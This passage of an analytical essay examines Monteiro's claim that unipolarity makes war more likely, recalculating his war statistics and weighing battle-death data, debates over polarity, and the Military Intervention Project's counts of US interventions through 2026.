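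Monteiro answers that temptation is close to what he means by offensive dominance, but that Layne does not say when a unipole will give in to it. A unipole's nature does not change, so it cannot explain why the unipole fights in some years and not others. This criticism of Layne's argument about temptation is fair, but Layne's causes can still apply to interventions in places such as Haiti and Somalia, where no government was trying to build a nuclear deterrent.

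Monteiro finds the argument about reputation more plausible, but prefers a version by the political scientist Todd Sechser that starts with the weak state. Suppose the United States demands a concession worth $5 to a weak state, and refusing would lead to a war costing that state $20. The weak state would lose less by conceding once than by fighting, but if it expects each concession to bring another demand, until it has given up $30 in all, it may do better to fight at once and show that it is not an easy target. The unipole would rather have the concessions than a war, but it cannot credibly promise that any demand will be its last.

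Sechser's argument may be a better general answer to the puzzle than Monteiro's argument about nuclear weapons, because it applies to any demand a weak state fears will lead to others. It also applies outside unipolar systems, since great powers with rivals can make repeated demands too. As in Monteiro's argument, unipolarity matters mainly because the weak state has nobody to help it refuse.

### Why Afghanistan fits poorly

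The war the United States began in Afghanistan in 2001 is hard to explain in any of these ways. Wohlforth finds it difficult to connect Monteiro's logic to the behavior of the Taliban, al-Qaeda or the Bush administration. The United States attacked the Taliban because they sheltered the group behind the September 11 attacks, and the Taliban were not building a nuclear deterrent. After such an attack, doing nothing might have seemed such a bad option that even the risk of war with another great power would not have stopped the United States.

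Taliaferro asked how terrorist groups fit into the theory. Monteiro answered that a group that captures a state can count as a recalcitrant minor power, but a group operating inside a state it does not control falls outside the theory. Al-Qaeda was a guest of the Taliban and did not govern Afghanistan, so it falls outside the theory. The theory can treat September 11 as a shock that pushed the United States toward offensive dominance, but it does not explain the attacks.

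Wohlforth also points out that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq soon became struggles between insurgents and new governments that the United States supported. By his estimate, these two conflicts account for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars between 1990 and 2012. A theory of war between states may explain why the United States invaded Iraq, but it needs a further argument to explain why the fighting lasted so long.

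### How much Monteiro claims

Monteiro opens his article by saying that he will not assess whether unipolarity is more peaceful than other systems. A few pages later, he calls unipolarity the most conflict-prone system of all, based on how often great powers have been at war. Wohlforth pointed out this contradiction in 2012. In the 2015 roundtable, Monteiro said more cautiously that he did not aim to argue that unipolarity is more prone to conflict than other systems. He considers such comparisons futile because wars are too rare for the available data to settle them.

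His claim that weak states are in more danger because they have no sponsor still relies on a comparison with systems in which they could find one. As Wohlforth suggests, a better test would compare disputes that are as alike as possible except for the number of great powers. If there are too few such disputes to compare, there is also too little evidence to confirm that the lack of a sponsor made the difference in Iraq.

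Monteiro's more limited aim was to challenge the view that a preponderance of power clearly promotes peace. For that, he needs only a plausible way for unipolarity to lead to war and a case in which it seems to have mattered. Iraq in 2003 comes close enough to make the challenge serious. To show that a second great power would have meant less war, he would also have to count the wars such a rival might have started, prolonged or joined.

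## Which wars are counted and which years are called unipolar

Monteiro's 2011/12 article compares systems, though he later called such comparisons futile. It uses the Correlates of War list of wars between states, which starts in 1816. He treats the years to 1945 as multipolar, 1946–89 as bipolar and 1990–2011 as unipolar, and counts how often the great powers of each period were at war. The last two rows of the table are recalculated from his counts and do not appear in his article.

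| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–89 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, spent at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Number of wars with a great power in them | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars for each great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Calendar years (recalculation) | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Wars per calendar year (recalculation) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

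Unipolarity is by far the least peaceful system by both of Monteiro's measures, but multipolarity is the least peaceful by the number of wars begun per calendar year. A war involving a great power began about every four years under multipolarity, every five and a half years under unipolarity and every fifteen years under bipolarity.

### Wars per power and wars per year

The ranking changes because the multipolar period had about six great powers at a time. Monteiro describes the 4.2 percent as the chance that a war involving a great power would break out "in any given year", but he divides by great-power years, so it is the rate per great power. The rate for the whole world was about six times higher.

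The recalculation works only if the 33 are separate wars rather than entries into war by individual states. Monteiro labels them as wars but does not list them. All eight of his great powers fought in the First World War and seven fought in the Second. If he had counted entries, those two wars would account for 15 of the 33, leaving too few for the Crimean War, the wars of Italian and German unification and the rest. Applying his dates for each great power to the Correlates of War list also gives about 33 separate wars, with a few borderline cases such as the war between Japan and China that began in 1894, a year before he ranks Japan as a great power.

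Monteiro's rate is harder to interpret because it counts each war once, however many great powers fought in it. A measure of how likely a great power was to enter a war would count the First World War eight times, once for each great power involved. Counting just the two world wars this way raises the multipolar total from 33 to 46 and the rate from 4.2 to 5.8 percent, still far below the unipolar rate of 18.2 percent.

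Great-power years are suitable for measuring how often a typical great power fights, but much less suitable for measuring how dangerous a system is, because adding a peaceful great power lowers the rate without preventing any wars. If China had counted as a second pole from 1990 to 2011 and had fought nobody, the share of great-power years at war would fall from 59 to 30 percent, while the rate per calendar year would stay at 0.18.

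Using calendar years creates a different problem, because a war is no longer counted when the states that fought it lose their great-power rank. Monteiro counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers during the Cold War. This excludes the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956, China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina in 1982. Including these four gives the Cold War 7 wars in 44 years, or 0.16 a year, almost the same as the unipolar rate. Keeping Britain, France, China and Russia on the list after 1990 would add nothing to the unipolar total, because Russia's short war with Georgia in 2008 killed too few people to qualify.

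Two of the periods have only three or four wars, so a single decision about which wars to count or which years to call unipolar can change the ranking. The calendar-year figures give some reason to think that multipolarity was the least peaceful of the three systems, but they are not enough to rank the other two.

### Where the 59 percent comes from

Wohlforth complained that the 59 percent figure just reflects the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Afghanistan alone accounts for 11 of the 13 years of war, because Monteiro dates that war from 2001 to the time of writing. The Gulf War and Kosovo account for one year each. The Iraq War adds none, because the United States was already at war in Afghanistan in every year that it fought in Iraq.

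For most of those years, the United States was fighting insurgents rather than another state. In the four wars on Monteiro's list, it fought a government only in 1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003. Counting only those four years gives 4 out of 22, or 18 percent, the same share as under multipolarity. Adding the 2011 air campaign against Libya's government, which is not on his list, would raise the share to 5 out of 22, or 23 percent.

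Monteiro counts the American campaign in Afghanistan after 2001 but seems to leave out the Soviet one of 1979–89. The Korean War (1950–53), the Soviet invasion of Hungary (1956) and the main American war in Vietnam (1965–73) would account for all 14 of his great-power years at war under bipolarity. In Afghanistan, Soviet troops fought rebels on behalf of a government they had installed, and it is hard to see why that should not count if the American campaign does. Including it raises the bipolar figure from 14 to 25 years out of 88, or 28 percent.

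If long wars against insurgents count, the unipole spent about twice as large a share of its time at war as the two superpowers did. The multipolar figure would also rise, because Monteiro's list of wars leaves out most of the colonial wars that Britain, France and other great powers fought against peoples without a recognized state. If wars against insurgents do not count, the wars on his list put great powers at war 18 percent of the time under multipolarity, 16 percent under bipolarity and 18 percent under unipolarity. His evidence therefore better supports a claim about how the United States used its army after 2001 than his claim that unipolarity is the most conflict-prone system.

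### Deaths in war since 1946

Wohlforth mainly argued in his 2012 reply that Monteiro had measured the wrong thing. The years since 1990 looked like the most peaceful in modern times, he said, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or a person's risk of being killed. He added that nearly all conflict researchers agreed.

Monteiro acknowledged that some scholars consider recent wars less deadly, but thought it was hard to say how much of the decline was due to the number of poles. He suggested that part of it might come from the American decision to build an expensive military designed to keep casualties low.

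Research on battle deaths supports Wohlforth's description of the trend. In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006) found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. They were responding to an article that had found a fairly constant risk from 1816 to 1997. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett attributed that finding to irregularities in the Correlates of War figures for deaths.

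The following table shows the risk in several years. The first three figures come from Human Progress, a Cato Institute data project, and the last two are calculated from the totals discussed below.

| Period | Battle deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| 1953 (peak) | 23 |
| Late 1950s | about 2 |
| Late 1960s | about 10 |
| 1989–2025, average | about 1 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 |

The Cold War figures vary so much because a few wars dominate them. According to Our World in Data (2016), war deaths after 1945 peaked three times, during the Korean War, the Vietnam War, and the 1980s wars in Afghanistan and between Iran and Iraq. The United States or the Soviet Union fought in three of these four wars, so the Cold War was far from peaceful for people outside Europe.

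The decline after 1945 came when the world became bipolar, so it is evidence against multipolarity but not for unipolarity. The later decline fits Wohlforth's view better, but the Iran–Iraq war ended in 1988 and the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, before Monteiro's unipolar period begins. Death counts also cannot show whether the end of a global rivalry or the arrival of a single pole mattered, because the two happened within about two years of each other.

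Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) changes sources at the same point, taking its figures before 1989 from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and later ones from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The two sources have similar definitions but may apply them differently. Where PRIO has no best estimate, the series uses PRIO's low estimate. If anything, this understates Cold War deaths, so the change of source is unlikely to have created the decline.

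### What the latest figures add

Wohlforth wrote in 2012, when the figures were near their most favorable. PRIO reports that every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every year between the end of the Cold War and 2013. Rustad (2026) finds in *Conflict Trends* that the five years from 2021 to 2025 had more battle deaths than the previous twenty years combined.

The latest release from Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of them, the most since 1992, killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the program's threshold for a war. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023.

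Wohlforth's claim no longer holds for the number of conflicts, at least if the period since 2013 counts as unipolar. But a conflict needs only 25 deaths in a year to enter the series, so some of those counted are fairly small. There are also far more states than in 1946, and so more governments that could be party to a conflict. The count of conflicts between states also depends on definitions. Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, the opening chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives six for 2025 and three for 2024. Both counts doubled in a year, so it is clearer that the number rose than by how much.

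The claim is better supported when peace is measured by a person's risk of dying in war. Rustad puts battle deaths in conflicts involving states at about 153,000 in 2025, or 1.9 per 100,000 in a world of about 8.2 billion people. That rate is roughly the level of the quietest years of the Cold War and less than a tenth of its peak. Our World in Data reports that wars killed around half a million people in some of the early postwar years.

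Civil wars account for most of the deaths. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), updated in October 2026, breaks down 4.2 million deaths from 1989 to 2025:

| Kind of violence | Deaths, 1989–2025 |
|---|---|
| Between a state and a non-state group | 2.1 million |
| Attacks on civilians by a state or armed group | 1.3 million |
| Between states | 510,000 |
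| Between non-state groups | 400,000 |

The first and third rows add up to about 70,000 deaths a year, or about 1 per 100,000 people, which is the average in the earlier table. None of these figures include deaths from hunger and disease caused by war.

Counting only wars between states leaves out most of the harm from the wars that Monteiro's theory is about, because the long insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan belong in the first row. It also gives a misleading picture of how deaths between states are spread over time. Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounts for roughly 370,000 of the 510,000 deaths in wars between states since 1989. The other wars between states, including the Gulf War and the invasion of Iraq, account for about 140,000, or under 4,000 a year.

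It also matters whether attacks on civilians count. About 800,000 of the deaths occurred in Rwanda, nearly all in the genocide of 1994, when American dominance was at its height. Wohlforth's preferred measure, the risk of dying in organized violence between groups, would presumably include them. In 1994 they alone came to about 14 for every 100,000 people in the world, which is higher than the rate of battle deaths in the late 1960s. A fair comparison would also have to include Cold War massacres, such as the Khmer Rouge's killing of well over a million people in Cambodia in the 1970s, but UCDP's data on such violence begin in 1989. Only battle-death data allow a reasonably consistent comparison across the whole period.

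Overall, the average person has faced less danger from war since 1989 than during the Cold War. The difference is large compared with the Cold War's worst years, small or absent compared with its best ones, and smaller in the 2020s than when Wohlforth made his argument.

### Rare large wars and frequent small ones

Monteiro's table gives the Second World War the same weight as the 1999 war over Kosovo, because each is one war involving a great power. Judged by deaths, a system with fewer wars can easily be worse than one with more.

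Suppose one system has a single war each century that kills 10 million people, and another has a war every five years that kills 100,000. The second system has twenty times as many wars, but they kill an average of 20,000 people a year, compared with 100,000 in the first. Yet in almost any decade, the first system would seem more peaceful to someone living in it.

Unipolarity might involve a trade of this kind, with more wars against weak states but a lower risk of an enormous one. Whether it is a good trade depends on how much the risk falls. A 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills 10 million people amounts to an average of 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose a dominant state reduces that chance but also brings smaller wars that kill 20,000 people a year. Reducing the chance to 0.7 percent would prevent an average of 30,000 deaths a year, more than the smaller wars cause, but reducing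 it only to 0.9 percent would prevent just 10,000.

The break-even point is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points in the annual chance of a great-power war, which is too small to detect in a few decades of history. For a war between nuclear powers that killed 100 million people, a reduction of 0.02 points would be enough. The case for accepting frequent small wars therefore has to rest mainly on theories about why great powers fight. Anyone who is fairly confident that dominance makes a great-power war less likely should accept the trade, even if the effect is slight.

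Averages don't show where the people killed in wars lived. A dominant state's smaller wars mostly kill people in weak countries such as Iraq, while a war among the great powers would also kill people in the countries that benefit most from avoiding one.

### Whether the unipolar period has ended

Monteiro's figures for unipolarity come from years that almost everyone considers unipolar. The years since are harder to use because scholars disagree about whether there is still only one pole.

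In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) accept that the United States has become less dominant over the past 20 years but still place it safely above China. In their reply to Shifrinson and other critics, they call the present system "partial unipolarity", as opposed to the total unipolarity that followed the Soviet collapse. They say that China and Russia, once unwilling to challenge the status quo even slightly, will now test the United States and can succeed if they choose small, easy targets.

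Shifrinson uses a less demanding definition, under which a pole need only be strong enough to affect other leading states' decisions in peacetime and to fight well against them in war. He thinks American behavior shows that the system is no longer unipolar. American policymakers and experts routinely argue that the country, despite a defense budget approaching $1 trillion, can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and Washington is trying to enlist India and Japan against China. He leaves open whether the new system is bipolar or multipolar.

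Brooks and Wohlforth object that by Shifrinson's definition even Ukraine is a pole, and that no period would ever have been unipolar. Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Serbia all defied the United States in the years when everyone agreed on its dominance. This is a good objection to the definition as worded, but it is less effective against Shifrinson's example of China, which could fight the United States on much more equal terms than Serbia could.

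The other critics in the same exchange mostly question whether the number of poles matters. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, would add the European Union as a pole, since its economy is nearly as large as China's. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that the EU cannot direct its members' armed forces the way a state directs its own. Robert Keohane, a political scientist, largely accepts their account of American power but thinks that a war between the United States and China would most likely grow out of a dispute such as Taiwan, whichever country was stronger. He notes that the two countries lack the habits of restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union developed after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he is right, the number of poles is a rather poor guide to the risk of war between the United States and China.

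Scholars have not come any closer to agreement since 2023:

- **One pole.** Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, describes an emerging consensus in Washington, Beijing, Moscow and New Delhi that the world is multipolar, and argues that the consensus is wrong.
- **Two poles.** Lind, in *Back to Bipolarity*, an article from 2024, concludes that China is a great power and by most measures a superpower, while Russia and India are not great powers. Tellis (2025), in *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities*, expects India to become more prominent without a matching increase in influence.
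- **Three competing powers.** Lynch (2026), in *Strategic Assessment 2025*, a volume from the US National Defense University, describes a contest among the United States, China and Russia.

Those who think the unipolar period is over also disagree about when it ended. Haggag lists three candidates: Vladimir Putin's defiant speech in Munich in 2007, the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia" in 2011, and the American national security strategy of 2017, which formally recognized great-power competition. These are all changes in what governments said or planned. They could happen without another state becoming a pole, because states can compete even when their power is very unequal.

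Dating the end of unipolarity by such events also risks making the peace argument circular. If unipolarity ends as soon as another major power mounts a serious challenge, the unipolar period will contain no serious challenges by definition. Brooks and Wohlforth mostly avoid this problem because for more than two decades they have tested for unipolarity by the size of the American lead in military, economic and technological strength. Lind also relies mainly on resources. The two sides disagree about how large a share of the leader's strength a second state needs to end unipolarity, but they can debate that without first deciding who caused which war.

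### How the choice of dates changes the score

If the only wars counted are the American war in Afghanistan (until 2021) and the Russian war in Ukraine (from 2022), Monteiro's method gives three different results for 2017 to 2025, depending on how the international system is classified.

| Great powers counted | Great-power years | Years at war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 5 | 56% |
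| United States and China | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| United States, China and Russia | 27 | 9 | 33% |

The first two rows omit the war in Ukraine, the deadliest war between states since the Cold War, because Russia is not classed as a great power there. A measure that excludes that war is a poor guide to how peaceful a system is.

A simpler approach is to count all the wars that happened under each system. The increase in violence since about 2013 then counts against either unipolarity or another system, depending on which years are called unipolar.

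| View of the system | Wars of 2013–2016, including Syria and Crimea | Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and later wars |
|---|---|---|
| Still unipolar | Count against unipolarity | Count against unipolarity |
| Unipolarity ended in 2017 | Count against unipolarity | Count against its successor |
| Unipolarity ended in 2007 or 2011 | Count against its successor | Count against its successor |

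In Lind's view, bipolarity is the successor to unipolarity. This fits poorly with Waltz's view that a system with two great powers is safest, although he was mainly concerned with war between the two, and the United States and China have not fought. If Russia counts as a third pole, the war in Ukraine is the kind of war critics of multipolarity would expect, in which a great power attacks a neighbor while the others argue about how much to help.

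Brooks and Wohlforth have the hardest task because they must count all of these wars as part of the unipolar record. They can answer that the change came from a narrower American lead, in which case the recent wars support the view that dominance keeps the peace. The timing fits this fairly well. But the American lead has narrowed mainly relative to China, while Russia has fought the large war. The two might be connected if Russia expected the United States to save its military strength for Asia. Russia's 2008 war with Georgia is also hard to reconcile with their account of an earlier period without even minimal challenges, unless that period ended within two decades of the Soviet collapse.

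### The war in Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, backed separatists in eastern Ukraine and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. Uppsala University counts at least 94,700 deaths in the war in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle deaths worldwide that year. According to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*, the researchers attribute 77,700 of the deaths to the Russian side and 14,000 to the Ukrainian side.

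If the system is still unipolar, the war in Ukraine is strong evidence against the idea that a dominant state prevents large wars everywhere. Wohlforth acknowledged in 1999, though, that his argument was weaker when a second-tier state threatened a country without close ties to the leader. Ukraine nearly fits this exception, because it had American aid and training before the invasion but no promise of defense. But the exception covers much of the world, and it now includes the deadliest war between states in more than thirty years.

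Brooks and Wohlforth play down the war's importance differently, arguing that even if Russia kept a fifth of Ukraine and China took Taiwan, neither state's international position would really change, whereas the losses American leaders feared during the Cold War would have shifted the balance of power. A war's effect on the balance of power is a reasonable test of whether the United States is still dominant, but a strange way to measure peace. It is also quite different from the individual risk of death, the measure Wohlforth preferred in 2012.

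Waltz's warning about NATO expansion suggests another way to blame unipolarity for the war in Ukraine. If the United States had faced a strong rival in Europe, it would not have extended the alliance toward Russia's borders, so Russia might have had less reason to fight. But when the Soviet Union was one of two poles, it sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep control of its neighbors, and Ukraine was not an independent state. A second pole might have prevented this war by leaving Ukraine less free.

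The other recent conflicts between states are also mixed evidence. Of the eight that NPR lists for 2025, four involved the United States or its close partner Israel: Israel against Iran, Syria and Yemen, and the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis. These look like the wars Monteiro expected, in which a dominant state or its regional ally fights a much weaker opponent. The other four were Russia against Ukraine, India against Pakistan, Thailand against Cambodia, and Afghanistan against Pakistan. They fit better with the view that wars spread when the leading state cannot or will not restrain others.

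The UCDP researchers favor the second interpretation. They wrote that the United States was turning against the order it had built, and that the record number of conflicts between states lends support to those who see the end of an American peace. But Therése Pettersson, a co-author, told NPR that the data cannot establish a causal link to specific American policies, and that the increase began before the current administration. If peace depends on American engagement, the world may have become more violent while the number of poles stayed the same. The recent wars would then be evidence against a choice the United States made, rather than against unipolarity itself.

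## Whether dominance made the United States use force more often

If peace depends partly on what the strongest state chooses to do, it matters whether the United States behaved differently once it had no equal. Monteiro's list of four wars is too short to show whether it did. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) covers many more events because it counts US threats, displays and uses of force abroad as well as wars. It compares the Cold War (1945–1990) with the years after 1990 and finds that interventions became significantly more frequent.

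Hägerdal and colleagues use statistical models called ARIMAX to estimate whether a change in polarity affects the number of interventions each year, beyond what earlier years and outside variables predict. Earlier years matter because a state with forces already in a region may find it easier to use them again, regardless of the number of poles. Even after controlling for previous interventions and the main variables in theories of intervention, they find a shift after 1990. They conclude that unipolarity may lead the dominant state into more disputes without necessarily increasing disputes across the system as a whole.

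The caution is appropriate, because the number of poles changed only once in the period they study. Any other lasting change around 1990 will look like an effect of unipolarity unless the model includes it. The rise also began too early for unipolarity to explain all of it. Toft and Kushi (2023) report in *Dying by the Sword* that the number of new interventions doubled from the 1970s to the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was still a pole, and kept rising until 2010.

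### What the dataset counts

The figures come from the Military Intervention Project, a dataset that Toft founded at Tufts University and all three authors helped build. It covers 1776 to 2019 and rates American hostility on a five-level scale: no military action, a threat of force, a display of force, a use of force, and war. The invasion of Iraq counts as one intervention, and sending an aircraft carrier to the Mediterranean as a warning can also count as one. The researchers required at least three scholarly sources for each case and put drone campaigns and the frontier wars against Native American nations in separate lists.

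Tufts Now, the university's news site, reports 393 interventions, 114 of them after 1989 and 72 since 2000. The 114 average 3.8 a year. *Empire by Numbers* (Holmes 2025), a fiercely critical history of American interventions based on Toft and Kushi's book, puts the Cold War rate at just under 2.5 a year. Their book gives a post-Cold War rate of 4.6 a year, but that figure seems to cover only the period up to the September 2001 attacks.

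The Correlates of War Project's older dataset, *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, also covers threats, displays and uses of force. Toft and Kushi compared an earlier version of it with their own data. That version, by contrast, showed American interventions becoming less frequent from 1990 onward. They could confirm only 186 of its 268 cases of American hostility, and they added about 200 that it lacked.

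The disagreement probably arises partly because the datasets have different purposes. The older one records disputes between states, so it tends to miss operations against rebels and terrorist groups, and it has almost no American activity in sub-Saharan Africa. Toft and Kushi's broader definition is better for measuring how often the United States uses its forces, but the older definition is closer to the subject of Monteiro's theory, conflict between the unipole and other governments. The evidence for an increase in such conflict is much weaker than the 2025 study suggests.

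The total also depends on how interventions are coded. An early project page, the Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Intervention Project (MIP)*, reported more than 500 interventions, over a third of them (at least 167) after 1999. The finished data include 72 since 2000. Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022) reports Kushi's view that the count for recent years is too low because some special operations remain classified.

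### Counting only force, or only wars

The increase probably includes more uses of force, even though threats and displays make up more than half of the dataset. Toft and Kushi count 30 interventions since 2000 that reached the level of force or war, or 1.5 a year. The Cold War had roughly 110 interventions of all kinds, and about 60 percent of them would have had to involve force to match that rate. The Cold War share was probably lower, since the share for the whole period since 1776 is only a little over 40 percent and Toft and Kushi say it has grown over time.

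They also say that force has become more common than display in recent years. This is hard to reconcile with their counts, since 30 out of 72 is 42 percent, about the same as the historical share. The evidence that the United States used force more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shifted from display to force.

The next table adds measures based on wars, using Monteiro's list and period for the years after the Cold War and only the American wars for the years before.

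| Measure | Cold War | After the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions of every kind | Just under 2.5 a year | 3.8 a year (1990–2019) |
| Wars against another state | 2 in 44 years | 4 in 22 years |
| Years spent at war | 13 of 44 (30%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| American deaths in the two largest wars | About 95,000 (Korea and Vietnam) | About 7,000 (Iraq and Afghanistan) |

The United States went to war more often after 1990 and spent more of its time at war, but its largest wars were far smaller than Korea and Vietnam, which were also much deadlier for the people who lived there. One war on the scale of Vietnam kills far more people than several on the scale of Kosovo, so whether dominance made the United States more warlike depends on whether we judge by how often it fought or by how many people its wars killed.

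### Explanations other than the missing rival

The attacks of September 11, 2001, cannot explain the whole increase, because most of it came earlier. Of the 114 interventions since 1989, 72 have occurred since 2000. That leaves 42 for the 1990s, or 4.2 a year, compared with 3.6 a year from 2000 to 2019. The attacks led to the invasion of Afghanistan and contributed to the later invasion of Iraq, so they account for a much larger share of the fighting than of the interventions.

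Unipolarity may also have been a partial cause of the attacks. A review published by the Society for US Intellectual History (S-USIH 2023) argues that great powers lost interest in weak states after the Cold War, which let civil wars drag on in some of them. These wars helped the growth of groups that resented American dominance and turned to terrorism. But Al-Qaeda grew out of the Afghan war of the 1980s, a contest between the superpowers, so unipolarity can be only part of the explanation.

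Toft and Kushi put more weight on American politics. They describe an alliance of congressional committees, federal agencies and defense lobbyists that kept military spending high after the Soviet threat ended, while diplomacy declined. The budget figures do not fit this account very well. According to Holmes, State Department spending rose from about 1 percent of Defense Department spending in the 1960s to 4 or 5 percent in recent years. By that measure, the United States relied less on its military as it intervened more often.

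A better version of the political explanation appears in The National Interest's *Why is America Addicted to Foreign Interventions?*, which argues that an intervention lets politicians look tough without seeming to put the country itself at risk, and that they can usually blame somebody else if it goes wrong. This is plausible, but it depends on the absence of a rival superpower, because an American president who bombed a Soviet client had to consider the risk of a nuclear crisis.

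Much the same is true of air power. Toft and Kushi argue that attempts to reduce American casualties make war a more acceptable tool of policy, citing the drone campaigns after September 2001 as an example. Drones and precision weapons would have existed in a bipolar world too, but they keep American losses low only against an enemy with poor air defenses. Soviet missiles and aircraft helped North Vietnam shoot down many American planes. Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011 had no patron supplying modern equivalents.

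Humanitarian aims are harder to assess. Kushi and Toft (*Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, 2023) accept that the interventions in Somalia, Bosnia, Kosovo and Libya all had some humanitarian justification, but object that such missions have usually failed to meet their humanitarian goals. Failure is weak evidence about motives, since governments often fail at what they sincerely attempt. Comparing cases where states did and did not intervene is more informative. *Great power interventions still predictable in an unpredictable world* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) reports that great powers are no more likely to intervene against governments that systematically abuse human rights than against others. A government that bought major weapons from a great power in the previous five years is about 60 percent more likely to receive military support in a civil war.

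That finding concerns great powers in general, so it does not rule out a humanitarian motive in Kosovo. But it suggests that concern for human rights cannot explain the overall pattern. The United States also did nothing to stop the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

The dataset also bears on Beckley's objection that a unipole has less reason to fight because it has less at stake. Toft and Kushi score each intervention by whether the target borders the United States, has colonial or alliance ties to it, or has important natural resources. After the Cold War these scores fell while interventions became more frequent. One would expect this if the greater ease of acting outweighed the lower stakes. The scores leave out the stake Beckley had most in mind, the danger that a rival would profit from an American defeat, but that stake must also have fallen when the rival disappeared.

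### Permission and restraint

American interventions after the Cold War varied widely, which fits Wohlforth's view that unipolarity permitted them without dictating them. *Integrated Realism and Hegemonic Military Intervention in Unipolarity* contrasts the huge effort in the Gulf War with the limited and abruptly ended one in Somalia. In Bosnia, the United States avoided military involvement for about four years and then sent a considerable force. The system had one pole throughout, so the number of poles cannot explain why American policy changed.

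The wars in Korea and Vietnam also support his argument. They were the two bloodiest wars the United States has fought since 1945, and it fought them largely because it had a rival superpower.

The superpowers also fought through others. The United States armed the contras, who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s, and it trained and funded El Salvador's army during a civil war in which the army massacred civilians. The Military Intervention Project counts threats, displays and direct uses of force by the United States itself, so it is likely to understate American involvement in such wars. S-USIH's review calls proxy war the Cold War's most common form of violent conflict and says that unipolarity reduced the need for it. Some of the increase after 1990 may therefore reflect a change from arming and funding others to fighting directly. Hägerdal and colleagues say their result may not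 hold for the system as a whole, and this possible change is one reason to take that caveat seriously.

The evidence for Wohlforth's claim that states can learn restraint is mixed. The United States became more reluctant to use force after Vietnam, and 1974 was the last year in which it began no new intervention. The Reagan administration adopted the Weinberger Doctrine, a set of conditions meant to keep the country out of unwinnable wars. Yet interventions doubled in the 1980s, so the reluctance lasted about a decade, even though the Soviet Union still gave the United States reason for caution.

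The number of new interventions fell in the 2010s, after the invasion of Iraq, although Toft and Kushi point out that this count leaves out the long wars already under way. American leaders seem to have learned to avoid occupying large countries, but they were much less reluctant to bomb.

### The record from Libya to 2026

In March 2011, the United States and its allies began an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, with a UN mandate to protect civilians. Russia and China abstained in the Security Council and did nothing to defend Gaddafi. His government fell that year, and rival militias then fought over the country.

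In 2014 the United States began a campaign against the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. The campaign fits Monteiro's theory badly, since the group was not a recognized state and the United States was defending the Iraqi government. But the group grew out of the insurgency that followed the American invasion of 2003, so one preventive war had led to another intervention in the same country eleven years later. This is close to Toft and Kushi's claim that each military response creates a bigger problem.

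American use of force increased again in 2025. The United States bombed the Houthis in Yemen in the spring and three Iranian nuclear sites in June, and from September it attacked boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Latin America. In January 2026 American forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela had close ties to Russia and China and no nuclear weapons program. The case therefore supports Monteiro's view that major powers make poor protectors, but not his argument that wars begin because weak states try to arm.

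On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Khamenei, and other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A ceasefire began in April, but ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that the two sides resumed fire in July, when the United States retaliated for Iranian attacks on commercial ships. A 60-day agreement expired on August 17 with no permanent settlement in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026).

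The war was still unresolved in early December, and estimates of the dead ranged from about 9,000 to 15,000. If Libya and Iran are added to Monteiro's list, the United States fought six wars against other states in the 37 years from 1990 to 2026, or 0.16 a year, compared with 0.05 a year during the Cold War.

### Whether the Iran war was preventive

The Iran war fits much of Monteiro's preventive logic. Iran was a recalcitrant minor power with a nuclear program, it was an enemy of an American regional ally, and no great power was willing to fight for it. The failure of diplomacy also looks like a commitment problem. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond those limits. After the American withdrawal, Iran had little reason to expect that another concession would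 keep it safe.

The claim that unipolarity makes the dominant state stricter about nuclear weapons has some support. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of how the United States secured the indefinite extension of the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1995, argues that states outside the treaty could evade pressure when there were two superpowers, and that unipolarity gave Washington the motive and the means to press harder. In 1995, however, the United States applied that pressure through diplomacy rather than force.

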